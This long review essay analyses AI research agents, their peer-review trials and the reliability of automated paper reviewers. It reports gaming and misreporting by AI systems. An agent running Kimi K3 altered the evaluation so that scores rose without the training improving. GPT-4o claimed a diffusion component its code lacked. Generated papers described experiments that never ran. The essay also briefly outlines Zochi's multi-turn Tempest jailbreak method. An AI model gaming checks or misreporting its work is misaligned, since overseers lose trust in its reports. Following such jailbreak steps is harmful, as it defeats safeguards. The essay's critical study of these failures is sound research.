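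The test hid up to four named numbers in a long text and asked for one of them. Redesigning the network and changing its training left accuracy at or below 51.7%. When the system instead weighted each part of the document by its relevance to the question, accuracy rose to 90.8%, and two further changes raised it to 98.0%. One of these two changes removes text unrelated to the question before the network reads it, so the document would need to be processed again for each new question, which loses some of the original method's appeal. The test is also artificial, and the team has not shown that the result carries over to ordinary documents.

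In the second case study, the system designed an evolution strategy, a method that searches for solutions by sampling many candidates and moving towards the best ones. The new strategy uses a small network with 364 learned parameters to adjust CMA-ES, an established evolution strategy. The team tested it on seven simulated robot tasks that the system had not used during the search, and it matched or beat CMA-ES on five. The team released it in evosax, a software library that Lange had written.

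The third task was to improve a program that trains a language model to solve mathematics problems. Test accuracy rose from 47.8% to as much as 68.0%, mainly from combining techniques that others had already published.

This task also exposed a gap in the rubrics, which had no item requiring the evaluation to stay the same. In two of three runs with the model Kimi K3, the agent changed the program to measure accuracy by a majority vote over several answers to each problem instead of grading one answer. The instructions asked for a better training method, but this change raised the score without improving the training. The automated checks passed these programs, and people found the problem only in a later audit.

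### The systems compared

The table gives costs as the developers report them, with dashes for missing figures. Agent Laboratory's cost covers only model fees, while the FARS cost also includes computing.

| System | Who picks the question | Who checks the output | Cost per paper | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | A person | Reviewer agents, plus a person in co-pilot mode | $2.33–13.10 | Public |
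| AI-Researcher | A person picks the reference papers, and either the person or the system picks the idea | Advisor agent | – | Public |
| FARS | The system, from nine starting topics | Agents and software during the run, volunteers afterwards | About $1,120 | System closed, papers and artifacts public |
| ResearchArena | The agent, within a set field | The agent itself, then other agents and the developers | About $9 | Public |
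| Agentic Scientist | A person sets the task, and the system picks hypotheses within it | Rubrics and an audit agent, plus people for the ALIFE paper | – | Public |

### How much comes from the scaffold

A coding agent has its own scaffold, so a research system built on a coding agent has one scaffold inside another. To find out how much the model, the coding agent and the outer research system each contribute, researchers have to change one and keep the others the same.

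Changing the model often makes a large difference. With AI-Researcher's scaffold, Claude models completed 87.5% of a set of implementation tasks and GPT-4o models completed 50%. A task counted as completed if the agent declared success, which is weak evidence, but other language models also rated the code written by Claude models as more correct, at 2.75 on a five-point scale compared with 1.0 for GPT-4o models. In one case, GPT-4o reported that it had built a diffusion transformer, a type of image generator, but the code had no diffusion component.

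ResearchArena's three agents also behaved very differently under the same guidelines. Empirical studies made up 87% of Codex's papers, while 79% of Kimi Code's papers proposed new methods. The agents differ in both their models and their built-in scaffolds, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

Lange and colleagues came closer to separating them. They ran 70 studies, covering five tasks with 14 combinations of model and coding agent. When the model stayed the same, changing the coding agent made little difference to an automated reviewer's scores, and no coding agent was consistently best. OpenCode, for example, ranked last with GPT-5.6 Sol but first with Opus 5. Newer models tended to score higher. But all 70 studies used the Agentic Scientist as the outer scaffold, so the results do not show how much that scaffold contributes.

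The team tested parts of the outer scaffold on the mathematics-training task, with three runs of each version. Two parallel workers matched a single worker's best score in less than half the time, but four workers did not improve the result further. Sharing memory between workers also sped up the search but did not significantly change the final scores.

Zhang and colleagues scored papers from FARS and ResearchArena with the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a public automated reviewer that reads a manuscript without its code. Claude Code averaged 5.45 out of 10 with ResearchArena's minimal scaffold, and FARS averaged 5.06. Here too, an elaborate scaffold was evidently not necessary for a convincing manuscript. However, the two projects differed in their topics, models and paper length, and the reviewer could not check whether the experiments were sound.

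Experience outside machine learning also suggests that newer models need less structure. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of coding agents a field, access to papers and tools, and an instruction to keep making useful progress. Within weeks the agents produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation and physical science, which the researchers' earlier tools had not achieved. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but expected a full review to take months. A computer can check a formal proof step by step, but a machine learning paper also depends on fair baselines and sound experiments.

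Kong and colleagues argue that organising the work, recording where each result came from and designing the feedback matter as much as model size. The case for this is strongest for checking. Kimi K3 was capable enough to find a way to raise its score without better training, and a rule requiring a fixed evaluation method could have caught this.

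## Evidence from blind peer review

In blind peer review, reviewers judge generated papers under the same rules as papers written by people, without knowing which are which. Lu and colleagues call this perhaps the fairest test of the AI Scientist's work. They ran it once, in early 2025, with three papers from version 2. Other groups have since reported acceptances of their own, usually with more human help.

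### The ICLR workshop trial

The team obtained consent from the leadership of ICLR, the organisers of its workshop "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", and the ethics board of the University of British Columbia, where several of the researchers worked. The researchers agreed in advance to withdraw the papers after review, whatever the outcome, because the field had no settled rules for publishing such work. They did not submit the papers to any other venue.

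By then people had already filtered the ideas and the finished manuscripts. According to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025), the team settled on three papers after talking to the organisers, to avoid overburdening the reviewers.

The workshop reviewed 43 papers, including these three. Reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones, and they could opt out of reading such papers. The warning may have made them stricter, though nobody measured its effect. The team also wrote its own reviews, with one score by workshop standards and another by main-conference standards. All scores in the table are out of 10.

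| Paper | Published scores from workshop reviewers | Team's workshop score | Team's main-conference score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional regularization | 6, 7, 6 | 5 (borderline accept) | 4 (borderline reject) |
| Pest detection | 3, 7, 4 | 3 (reject) | 2 (strong reject) |
| Label noise | 3, 3 | 3 (reject) | 2 (strong reject) |

The first paper's average score of 6.33 was above the workshop's usual acceptance threshold and placed it in roughly the top 45% of submissions. The organisers knew that the team would withdraw the paper, so they skipped the meta-review, in which they would normally weigh the reviews and make a decision. Sakana AI acknowledged that the organisers could in theory still have rejected it. Lu and colleagues report that the organisers later said they would in all likelihood have accepted it.

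Two of the paper's three reviewers allowed the team to publish their reviews. One gave the paper a 7 and was fairly confident. The other gave it a 6 with a confidence of 2, which means the reviewer quite likely misunderstood central parts of the paper.

### The paper that passed

Compositional generalization is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. A network that has learned to work out 3 + 4 and 7 × 2 should also manage 3 × 2. The AI Scientist proposed that networks would do this better if their internal state changed little from one symbol to the next, and it added a penalty to the training loss to encourage this:

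$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{main}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\lVert h_{t+1}-h_t\rVert^2$$

Here $L_{\text{main}}$ is the squared error of the predicted answers, $T$ is the number of symbols in the expression, $h_t$ is the network's state after symbol $t$, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The system trained an LSTM, an older network design that reads a sequence one item at a time, on 1,000 short arithmetic expressions and tested it on 200. Larger values of λ shrank the penalized quantity, as intended, but test accuracy stayed at about 84% or fell.

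This negative result suited a workshop on ideas that did not work. Yamada and colleagues report that the reviewers liked the analysis of the failure. The reviewers also asked why small changes in state should help, and they wanted to see other types of network and tasks beyond arithmetic.

The team then examined the code and found problems that neither published review mentions. The penalty acted on the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each symbol before the LSTM reads it, instead of on the LSTM's state. In effect, it pulled the representations of "3" and "+" towards each other.

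The test set had a more serious fault. The paper described its 200 expressions as unseen in training, but the code drew both sets at random from the same small pool. Yamada and colleagues regenerated the data ten times and found that about 57% of the test set overlapped with the training set.

The real overlap was probably much higher. Each expression joins two digits from 1 to 9 with one of two operators, so there are only 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 possible expressions. The chance that a particular one appears in 1,000 random training examples is 1 − (161/162)^1000, or about 99.8%. Counting each distinct shared expression once and then dividing by all 200 test items, repeats included, would give the 57% figure. If that is how the team counted, almost every test question had already appeared in training, so the experiment barely tested new combinations and its negative result is poor evidence against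 the penalty. Broken experiments often show no improvement, so this kind of fault may be easier to miss at a workshop for negative results.

The system also misread one of its own results. It added attention, a mechanism that lets a network weigh different parts of its input, and this version scored 100% on the test, while the plain LSTM scored about 85%. The paper described the two as similar. When the team reran both with numbers from 10 to 19, accuracy fell to 56% with attention and to zero without it. The paper also had smaller errors, including listing the wrong dropout settings and crediting the LSTM to a 2016 textbook instead of the 1997 paper that introduced it.

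### The two that did not

The label-noise paper examined whether wrong labels in the training data make a classifier's stated confidence less reliable. The paper concluded that temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence, helps only a little, but the system had written code for the method and never used it. Yamada and colleagues suspect that the writing model reported the experiment as done because its input included the plan and the code. One reviewer thought the paper was an unfinished draft, partly because some references appeared as question marks.

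The system could not fetch suitable data for the pest-detection paper by itself, so a person downloaded a set of crop photographs and cut it to a tenth of its size to save time. The paper described "multi-dataset training", but in the final code each model trained on a single dataset. An earlier version of the code combined the datasets but failed to run properly, so the system used a simpler version that ran without errors.

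One reviewer of this paper gave it a 7 and accepted that the experiments supported the findings. Another gave it a 3 and called the experiments unmotivated and the conclusions misleading.

### Carl and Zochi

AI News (2025) reported in March that Carl, a system from the Autoscience Institute, had written papers accepted by ICLR's Tiny Papers track. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026) reports that three of Carl's four submissions were accepted, with varying amounts of human input. The reviewers did not know that Carl was an AI system.

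In a footnote, Sakana AI describes a rival group's Tiny Papers submissions, which appear to be those of Autoscience's agent Carl. According to Sakana AI, people wrote the related-work sections, polished the language and corrected citations and formatting. Reviewers on average recommended rejection, but the track accepted the papers because it aims to be inclusive. Sakana AI is a competitor, though its description draws on the other group's own report and the published reviews. Autoscience later announced that an ICLR workshop had accepted a full-length paper by Carl (Buntz, 2025, *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically peer-reviewed paper*). The company said that people had edited only that paper's citations and formatting.

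Zochi, a system from the company Intology, got further when the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), a leading conference on language processing, accepted its paper for the main proceedings. The conference received more than 8,300 submissions and accepted 1,700 for the main proceedings, about 20%. Intology says in its announcement, reposted on the forum LessWrong as *zochi publishes a paper*, that the paper's final meta-review score of 4 put it in the top 8.2%.

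The paper is about jailbreaking, or getting a language model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse. Zochi's method, Tempest, holds a conversation over several turns, explores different continuations in parallel and builds on any partial compliance. It succeeded every time against GPT-3.5-turbo and 97% of the time against GPT-4. An attack's success rate gives an automated research system a clear number to improve, and many research questions have no such number.

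Intology describes Zochi as having passed peer review independently, but people did quite a lot:

- They chose the field, "novel jailbreaking methods".
- They made the figures, formatted the citations and corrected minor writing errors.
- They reviewed the paper internally several times and checked all the results and code.
- They wrote the rebuttal, the authors' reply to the reviewers, without using Zochi.

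The checking matters most for a comparison with the AI Scientist, because anyone who checked the arithmetic paper's code before submission could have found the overlapping test set. A preliminary version of Tempest had also appeared at an ICLR workshop before Zochi improved the design and ran more experiments for ACL.

Whether Zochi's paper Tempest counts as AI-generated depends on how much human work one allows. The Vector Institute stated in a July 2026 summary of work by Lu and colleagues, one of whom is on its faculty, that no AI-generated paper had yet met the standard for a main conference. That claim is defensible only if the human work on Tempest disqualifies it. The same question applies to the Error Diffusion paper that ALIFE accepted in 2026, because researchers at Sakana AI chose its topic and corrected it before submission.

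### A conference for AI authors

Agents4Science, held online in October 2025, required every paper to have an AI system as its main author. Everyone involved knew this, so the conference could not test whether generated papers match the quality of human ones. Its advantage is that the organisers also published the rejections.

*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports 315 submissions from all fields of science, of which 253 were complete. About 64% of these were on AI and machine learning. Three language models reviewed every complete paper, and a human expert also reviewed each of the 79 highest-scoring papers. The organisers accepted 48, or 19% of the complete submissions.

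Authors had to estimate how much of the work AI had done at each of four stages: forming the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the results and writing. Papers with at least 95% AI work at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of acceptances. About 7 of these 59 or so papers were accepted (12%), compared with 21% of the rest. *The Denario project* (2025), which describes a research system that had a paper at the conference, counts only five of the accepted papers as fully AI-generated.

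Bianchi and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that better papers tended to involve people more. With so few papers, though, a gap this large would appear about one time in nine even if both groups had the same chance of acceptance. Papers with mostly AI work at every stage made up nearly the same share of submissions (56.7%) and acceptances (55.3%). Submitters also estimated their own contributions, and nobody checked the estimates.

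The organisers' software searched the web for every reference in every paper, and 56% of the papers had at least one reference it could not find. A search can miss a real publication, but several authors also complained that their models had invented references, overstated weak results and written faulty code.

### Counting acceptances and failures

One acceptance out of three at the ICLR workshop is weak evidence about the AI Scientist's quality. The workshop accepted about 70% of its papers. If three average papers were reviewed independently, the chance of no acceptances would be 0.3³ = 0.027, and the chance of exactly one would be 3 × 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.189. Three average papers would therefore get at most one acceptance about 22% of the time. The result is slightly disappointing but gives no strong reason to think the AI Scientist's selected papers were below average.

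The result gives no strong reason to think the papers were good, either. A 95% confidence interval for the chance that such a paper passes runs from about 1% to 91%. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Scientific American that she thought a mediocre graduate student could do as well at a venue that accepts 70% of papers (*An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready*).

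The number of attempts matters even more. If each paper has a chance $p$ of acceptance and the outcomes are independent, $n$ submissions produce at least one acceptance with probability

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Chance per paper | 1 submission | 3 submissions | 10 submissions | 20 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 65% | 88% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 89% | 99% |

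A system whose papers are nearly always rejected can thus still get one accepted if its developer keeps submitting. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that a developer can submit many papers, announce the successes and never mention the failures. Generating many papers would not cost much. Jeff Clune, one of the leaders of the AI Scientist project, told Scientific American that a paper cost around $140, so twenty would cost about $2,800.

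Lu and colleagues ruled this out for their trial by disclosing all three submissions and using one venue. Autoscience's tally of three out of four also includes a failure. Intology says it submitted only one paper because it considered that paper valuable enough to publish.

These results still depend on people choosing which papers to submit. If one manuscript in ten is good enough and people can recognise it, a batch of twenty will contain at least one good manuscript 88% of the time. It is not known how many of the AI Scientist's unselected manuscripts would have passed review in the workshop trial. Intology does not say how many projects Zochi had completed when the company picked Tempest.

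### How much luck a decision involves

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS measured the randomness of its reviewing by having two committees judge the same papers separately. According to Kirgis and colleagues' summary of the two experiments, about half of the variation in review scores was subjective, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of the accepted papers.

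The 2021 figures that Lu and colleagues use to represent human reviewers are similar. One committee rejected 52% of the papers that the other had accepted and accepted 17% of those the other had rejected. If two committees each accepted a random quarter of the papers, they would disagree on about 38% of them, and each would reject three quarters of the papers the other accepted. Reviewing at NeurIPS is clearly better than random selection, but one acceptance is still weak evidence about a paper. These experiments covered the main conference, and a workshop's decisions could be more or less consistent.

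Two committees can agree on a paper and both be wrong. If two had reviewed the arithmetic paper, both would probably have believed that its test expressions were new. NeurIPS asks reviewers to examine a paper's main arguments but not to verify every line, and as submissions have multiplied, more papers have gone to reviewers who are inexperienced or work in another area. Kirgis and colleagues therefore had researchers who had studied a question themselves grade an agent's work on it, so the graders knew the subject well but the grading was not blind.

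### An early point on a curve

Lu and colleagues concede that the AI Scientist cannot yet produce workshop papers consistently, but argue that its trajectory matters more. They write that once something begins to work in machine learning, larger models, more computing power and better techniques can take it past human performance within a few years. They cite research showing that the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete doubles about every seven months, and expect this to remove many of the system's problems with writing and debugging code. The Vector Institute's summary calls the present system "a floor, not a ceiling". Clune told Scientific American that the papers are "okay but not great", and predicted a short period of low-quality submissions followed by rapid scientific advances.

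The peer-review result dates quickly. The three papers came from models released in 2024, and one acceptance in three is almost no evidence of what a system with much newer models would achieve. A single trial also cannot show how fast papers are improving. To show that, Lu and colleagues rely on scores from their own Automated Reviewer, which are higher for papers produced with newer models.

It is also uncertain which faults will disappear as models improve. The arithmetic paper's main fault was that its code, which ran without trouble, tested the wrong thing. Being able to work on longer tasks would not necessarily help a system notice this. Lu and colleagues say that confident errors have been surprisingly hard to fix and that it is unclear whether AI systems can make great conceptual leaps.

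The obvious next step would be to repeat the trial with newer models but keep the number of submissions and the amount of human selection the same. Repeating it at a main conference would probably require special permission. Yanan Sui, senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that the main conference does not allow purely AI-written papers and that authors must explain how they used AI. He also acknowledged that conferences usually have no reliable way to detect AI-generated work.

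## Evidence from automated reviewers

Three workshop submissions are far too few to show whether one version of a research system writes better papers than another. An automated reviewer, a language-model system that reads a paper and returns scores or a decision, can grade hundreds of papers quickly and cheaply. Much of the evidence that research systems are improving comes from such scores, so the strength of that evidence depends on how closely the scores match the quality of the research.

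### How the Automated Reviewer works

Sakana AI's Automated Reviewer, which Lu and colleagues describe in *Nature*, uses OpenAI's o4-mini to write five reviews of each manuscript, following the NeurIPS guidelines for reviewers. Each review includes a summary, strengths, weaknesses and questions. It also includes scores for soundness, presentation and contribution, an overall score from 1 to 10, and a preliminary decision to accept or reject. The model then acts as area chair, using all five reviews to make the final decision.

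The five reviews come from one model reading one text, so they are less independent than reviews by five people. Lu and colleagues tested the 2024 version, which used GPT-4o, and found that combining five reviews made the results less variable but hardly more accurate. Showing the model an example review and having it revise its own review each raised accuracy by about two percentage points. A review cost $0.25 to $0.50.

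### Validation on conference decisions

The team tested the Automated Reviewer on ICLR papers, because ICLR publishes the papers it rejects as well as those it accepts. Two error rates describe the results. The false positive rate is the share of conference-rejected papers that the reviewer accepts. The false negative rate is the share of conference-accepted papers that it rejects. Balanced accuracy combines them, giving equal weight to both groups of papers:

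$$\text{balanced accuracy} = 1-\frac{\text{false positive rate}+\text{false negative rate}}{2}$$

A reviewer that rejects everything scores 0.5, however few papers the conference accepted.

Old ICLR decisions may be in a model's training data, so the team tested papers from 2017–2024 separately from papers from 2025, which came after o4-mini's training cutoff. The human figures come from the 2021 NeurIPS two-committee experiment.

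| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.17 | 0.62 |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| Random decisions, ICLR 2025 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The drop from 0.69 to 0.66 is within the margin of error, so memorised decisions probably explain little of the performance. The Automated Reviewer matches the human committee on balanced accuracy, but it errs towards leniency, whereas the committee was strict. It accepted roughly two thirds of the 2025 papers, although ICLR had accepted only 44% of that sample. Its false positive rate is no better than a coin flip's, so its above-chance accuracy comes entirely from rarely rejecting papers that ICLR accepted.

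Lu and colleagues also report that the Automated Reviewer beats people on the F1 score, which combines the share of its acceptances that are correct with the share of good papers it accepts. This comparison is misleading because F1 rises when a sample contains more accepted papers. Random decisions on the ICLR 2025 papers score 0.48, close to the human committee's 0.49 at NeurIPS, and accepting every ICLR paper would score about 0.61. The team acknowledges that the two pools differ but says no better human comparison exists.

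The 2024 paper had a similar problem. The GPT-4o reviewer's scores correlated at 0.18 with the average human score, while two human reviewers' scores correlated at only 0.14 with each other. Lu and colleagues concluded that the GPT-4o reviewer agreed with the average reviewer more closely than individual reviewers agreed with each other. But an average of several scores contains less noise than a single score, so any reviewer will agree with it more closely. If every pair of human reviewers correlates at 0.14, one of them should correlate at about 0.21 with the average of three others, higher than the GPT-4o reviewer's 0.18.

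Newer models have not made acceptance much easier to predict. *PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026) tested models such as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using a prompt in the style of the AI Scientist's, on ICLR papers from 2025 and 2026, half of which had been accepted. The best model was right about 65% of the time, and a small model that the team trained on past decisions reached 68%. For papers with middling human ratings, every model was close to chance. Acceptance decisions are partly random, and the team estimates very roughly that even a perfect predictor would be right only about 80% of the time.

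### What an acceptance is worth

A false positive rate of 0.52 does most damage when good papers are rare. Suppose that 100 papers in a batch of 1,000 deserve acceptance. At the 2025 error rates, the Automated Reviewer would accept 83 of those 100 and also 468 of the other 900. The share of its acceptances that deserve it is

$$\frac{0.10\times 0.83}{0.10\times 0.83+0.90\times 0.52}=\frac{0.083}{0.551}\approx 15\%$$

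With the human committee's error rates, 24% of acceptances are correct. Human acceptance is weak evidence too, but the committee accepts 153 undeserving papers, compared with 468 for the Automated Reviewer. If only 1% of the papers deserve acceptance, which may be closer to the truth for some research systems, fewer than 2% of the Automated Reviewer's acceptances are correct. These figures are based on the assumptions that the conference's decisions are correct and that the error rates stay the same for a new batch of papers.

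A stricter cutoff would let through fewer bad papers but miss more good ones. In 2024, when the GPT-4o reviewer used the decisions in its own reviews instead of a score threshold, it accepted only 4% of the papers ICLR had rejected, but it also missed 76% of those ICLR had accepted. At those rates, if 10% of the papers in a batch were good, about 40% of the papers it accepted would be good. The right cutoff depends on whether it is worse to publish a bad paper or to reject a good one.

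### From human papers to generated ones

A reviewer that sees only the manuscript has to judge the experiments from their description. This works to some extent for human-written papers, because researchers who describe several datasets, fair baselines and careful ablations have usually run those experiments. Presentation also carries information, since Konan and colleagues' models did better with images of the pages, including figures and layout, than with text alone.

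Language models weaken the link between a paper's description and the work behind it, because they can write a fluent methods section and a tidy table whatever happened in the code. For example, the label-noise paper from the ICLR workshop trial drew a conclusion about temperature scaling although its code never used the method. An automated reviewer can therefore agree with ICLR's decisions on human papers and still be much less accurate on generated ones. Lu and colleagues validated their reviewer on conference submissions, so their results don't measure its error rate on papers from the AI Scientist.

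The automated reviewer gave version 1's diffusion paper 5 out of 10 and rejected it, citing the simple datasets, the lack of theory and the computing cost. Its review included a request for more detail about the enlarged input but did not identify that the enlargement had no effect, a fault Lu and colleagues found by reading the code.

Automated reviewers are better at finding faults that are visible in the text. For *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) inserted errors into papers from eight fields, including false claims, faulty reasoning and flawed experimental designs. GPT-5.5 found 59.8% of them with a single prompt and 71.6% when used in OpenAIReview, a system that checks a paper passage by passage against a running summary. Neither result measures how often a reviewer would catch a paper whose text is consistent but misreports its experiments.

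There is some evidence that automated reviewers' scores reflect the quality of generated papers. On the diffusion template in 2024, the GPT-4o reviewer gave average scores of 3.82 to papers written with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.70 with GPT-4o, 3.32 with DeepSeek Coder and 2.30 with Llama. When Lu and colleagues read the papers, they also ranked Claude's first and GPT-4o's second. But the lowest-ranked papers often lacked whole sections or results, which any reader could see without examining the code.

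### Scores that rise with newer models and longer searches

Lu and colleagues used the Automated Reviewer to support their main claims about progress. They had the AI Scientist write papers with models ranging from GPT-4 to Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5, and plotted the papers' scores against the models' release dates. Papers from newer models scored higher, and release date accounts for about half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.517). The team reports that recent models produce papers close to the borderline for workshop acceptance, and argues that future versions of the system will be substantially more capable.

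Scores rose with the number of experiments allowed in version 2's tree search. But across the four search budgets tested, with 30 papers at each, all the average scores were between roughly 3.2 and 4.0, on a scale where 4 is a borderline reject.

These trends could be real even if the scores are too high. If the Automated Reviewer overrated every paper by one point, the slope would still be right. The slope is misleading only if the error grows as the models improve, and there is good reason to suspect it does. Newer models write more convincing prose as well as better code, and a reviewer that cannot see the code may reward both. A longer search gives the system more results to report, and the system selects experiments partly on the quality of their figures.

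I would not be surprised if much of the improvement were genuine, since working code is plainly easier for newer models to produce.

 Separating the two effects would take grades from people who had inspected the code behind the same papers.

### The Stanford Agentic Reviewer

Zhang and colleagues checked the Stanford Agentic Reviewer before relying on its scores for their 117 agent-written papers. They ran it on 200 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, half accepted and half rejected, and compared its scores with those of the human reviewers.

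| Papers | Stanford Agentic Reviewer | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 accepted | 5.59 | 6.54 |
| 100 rejected | 5.34 | 5.02 |
| Gap | 0.25 | 1.52 |

The gap of 0.25 points is small compared with the standard deviation of scores within each group, which is 0.59 for accepted papers and 0.75 for rejected ones. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a random accepted paper would outscore a random rejected one only about 60% of the time. Comparing this gap with the one in human scores is somewhat unfair, because ICLR's area chairs used those human scores to decide which papers to accept. A second, independent group of human reviewers would show a smaller gap.

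The Stanford Agentic Reviewer does not return a decision, so Zhang and colleagues read each review and labelled it as an acceptance or a rejection. By these labels, it accepted 76% of the papers that ICLR accepted and 52% of those that ICLR rejected. This gives it a balanced accuracy of 0.62 and the same false positive rate as the Automated Reviewer.

Claude Code's papers scored 5.45 on average, just above the 5.42 that Zhang and colleagues calculated for the average human submission. With 39 papers, the standard error of Claude Code's average is about 0.11, so it is compatible with the averages for both accepted and rejected human papers. The written reviews were less favourable, amounting to acceptance for 41% of Claude Code's papers, 22% of those from FARS, 13% of Codex's and 5% of Kimi Code's, all below the 52% for rejected human papers. Zhang and colleagues concluded that nobody should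 rely on this reviewer alone. Scores fell further when they used reviewers that could also see the code.

### Three models judging five systems

Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026), in *Can AI Evaluate AI Scientists?*, tried to make automated review more reliable by using models from three companies. They gave 15 research proposals generated by FARS to both versions of the AI Scientist and to CycleResearcher, a system trained with feedback from its own reviewer model. A fourth system, Data-to-Paper, received the matching datasets instead. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the 60 resulting papers and FARS's own 15 on a scale from 1 to 5.

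FARS's papers received an average score of 2.14 from GPT-5.4 and 2.47 from both Claude and Gemini. Claude gave all 60 papers from the other systems the lowest possible score, and Gemini did the same for all but one. Claude's and Gemini's scores had a rank correlation of 0.907, which Ravideshik and Kejriwal took as evidence that the method is reliable. GPT-5.4's scores had a correlation of only about 0.32 with Claude's and with Gemini's.

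The high correlation comes almost entirely from the gap in scores between the FARS papers and all the others. Among the 15 FARS papers, where Gemini and Claude each gave a range of scores, the correlation calculated from the published scores is about 0.17. Both models gave most of the papers very low scores, but they differed on which of the better papers were best.

The comparison also favours FARS in several ways. The other four systems ran on GPT-4o, a much older model, and worked from FARS's proposals or data. Each version of the AI Scientist wrote three papers per proposal, and a language model merged them into one, so the reviewers never scored an unmodified AI Scientist paper. There were no human ratings to check the scores against.

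Agreement between models is weak evidence of accuracy because models tend to make similar judgments. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei et al., 2026) compared AI and human scores for 60 ICLR 2026 papers. The AI scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with the human scores. The average score was 7.3 from GPT-5.1, 6.1 from Claude and 4.3 from human reviewers.

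Baumann and colleagues also examined 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had received at least one human review and one that detection software classified as AI-generated. The average human score ranked a random accepted paper above a random rejected one 82% of the time, compared with 71% for the average AI score. This comparison is fairer than Zhang and colleagues' because the area chairs had both kinds of review, although the human scores may have done better partly because there were more human reviews per paper.

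### Models judging work like their own

Automated review becomes circular when similar models write, select and grade a paper. In *The Little Scientist*, Smith (2026) criticizes the AI Scientist for this, saying that its reviewer shares the biases of the model that generates the papers. A model that misses an overlap between training and test data when it writes the code may well miss it again when it reads the paper. Using a reviewer model from another company reduces this risk, but the correlation of 0.49 between AI reviewers suggests that some risk remains.

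Selecting papers or revisions by their automated review scores adds a separate error. Agent Laboratory revises its reports to raise an automated reviewer's scores, so a high score from the same reviewer is like a high test accuracy after tuning hyperparameters on the test set. If scores and quality are roughly normal with correlation $r$, picking the highest-scoring of ten papers raises the expected score by 1.54 standard deviations but the expected quality by only $1.54r$. If $r = 0.4$, expected quality rises by about 0.6 standard deviations, and the rest of the apparent gain is error. Baumann and colleagues also found that having a language model rewrite a paper could raise its AI review scores without improving the science.

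It is less clear whether automated reviewers favour machine-written papers as such. *LLM-REVal* (2025) reports a simulation in which language-model reviewers accepted 78% of papers written by language models and 49% of those written by people. By contrast, *AiraXiv* (2026), which describes a publishing platform for human and AI researchers, found that AI reviewers gave lower scores to AI-generated submissions than to human ones, among both accepted and rejected papers.

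*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) suggests that a language-model reviewer can appear to favour papers written with a language model's help because it is lenient towards weak papers. GPT-4o scored papers from ICLR 2025 higher than human reviewers did, by 2.2 points for papers written with noticeable help from a language model and by 1.6 points for the others. Among accepted papers, the gap was about 0.7 points for both groups. GPT-4o gave nearly every paper a 6 or 7, which inflated weak papers' scores most, and papers written with a language model's help were more often weak. The study covered papers with AI assistance, not papers from end-to-end systems, but leniency towards weak papers would be just as serious a problem for those systems, since most of their papers are weak.

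### A cheap first filter

Automated reviewers are more useful for deciding which papers people should read. In the batch of 1,000 papers with 100 good ones, the Automated Reviewer would reject 449 papers, including only 17 of the good ones, and leave 551 for people to read. Agents4Science used its language-model reviewers to choose which papers human experts would read.

Filtering papers is also easier than judging them, because a filter mainly needs to separate clearly weak papers from strong ones. Nguyen and colleagues tested this with pairs of ICLR and NeurIPS papers from the two extremes, chosen by citations, awards and review scores. They counted the problems a reviewer raised, expecting more for the weaker paper in each pair. OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 got 83% of the pairs right. Its accuracy fell to 66% when the strong papers were randomly sampled from those the conferences had highlighted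 and the weak ones from rejections.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports on a trial at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, where a system reviewed all the papers within 24 hours for less than $1 each. In a survey with 5,834 responses, participants preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy.

Automated reviewers' written criticisms may be more useful than their scores. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. A reviewer based on GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a combined measure of correctness, significance and evidence, compared with 48.2% for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers also found problems that no human reviewer had raised. But their criticisms overlapped far more than the human reviewers' did, so a second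 AI reviewer adds less than a second person would.

Users of such a filter have to calibrate it for each model. In Lu and colleagues' 2024 tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 95% of the papers that ICLR had rejected, while GPT-4o-mini rejected 94% of those ICLR had accepted. Even with a sensible cutoff, 468 of the 551 papers that pass the filter in the example do not deserve acceptance, and people still have to identify them.

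## Independent tests of the open-source systems

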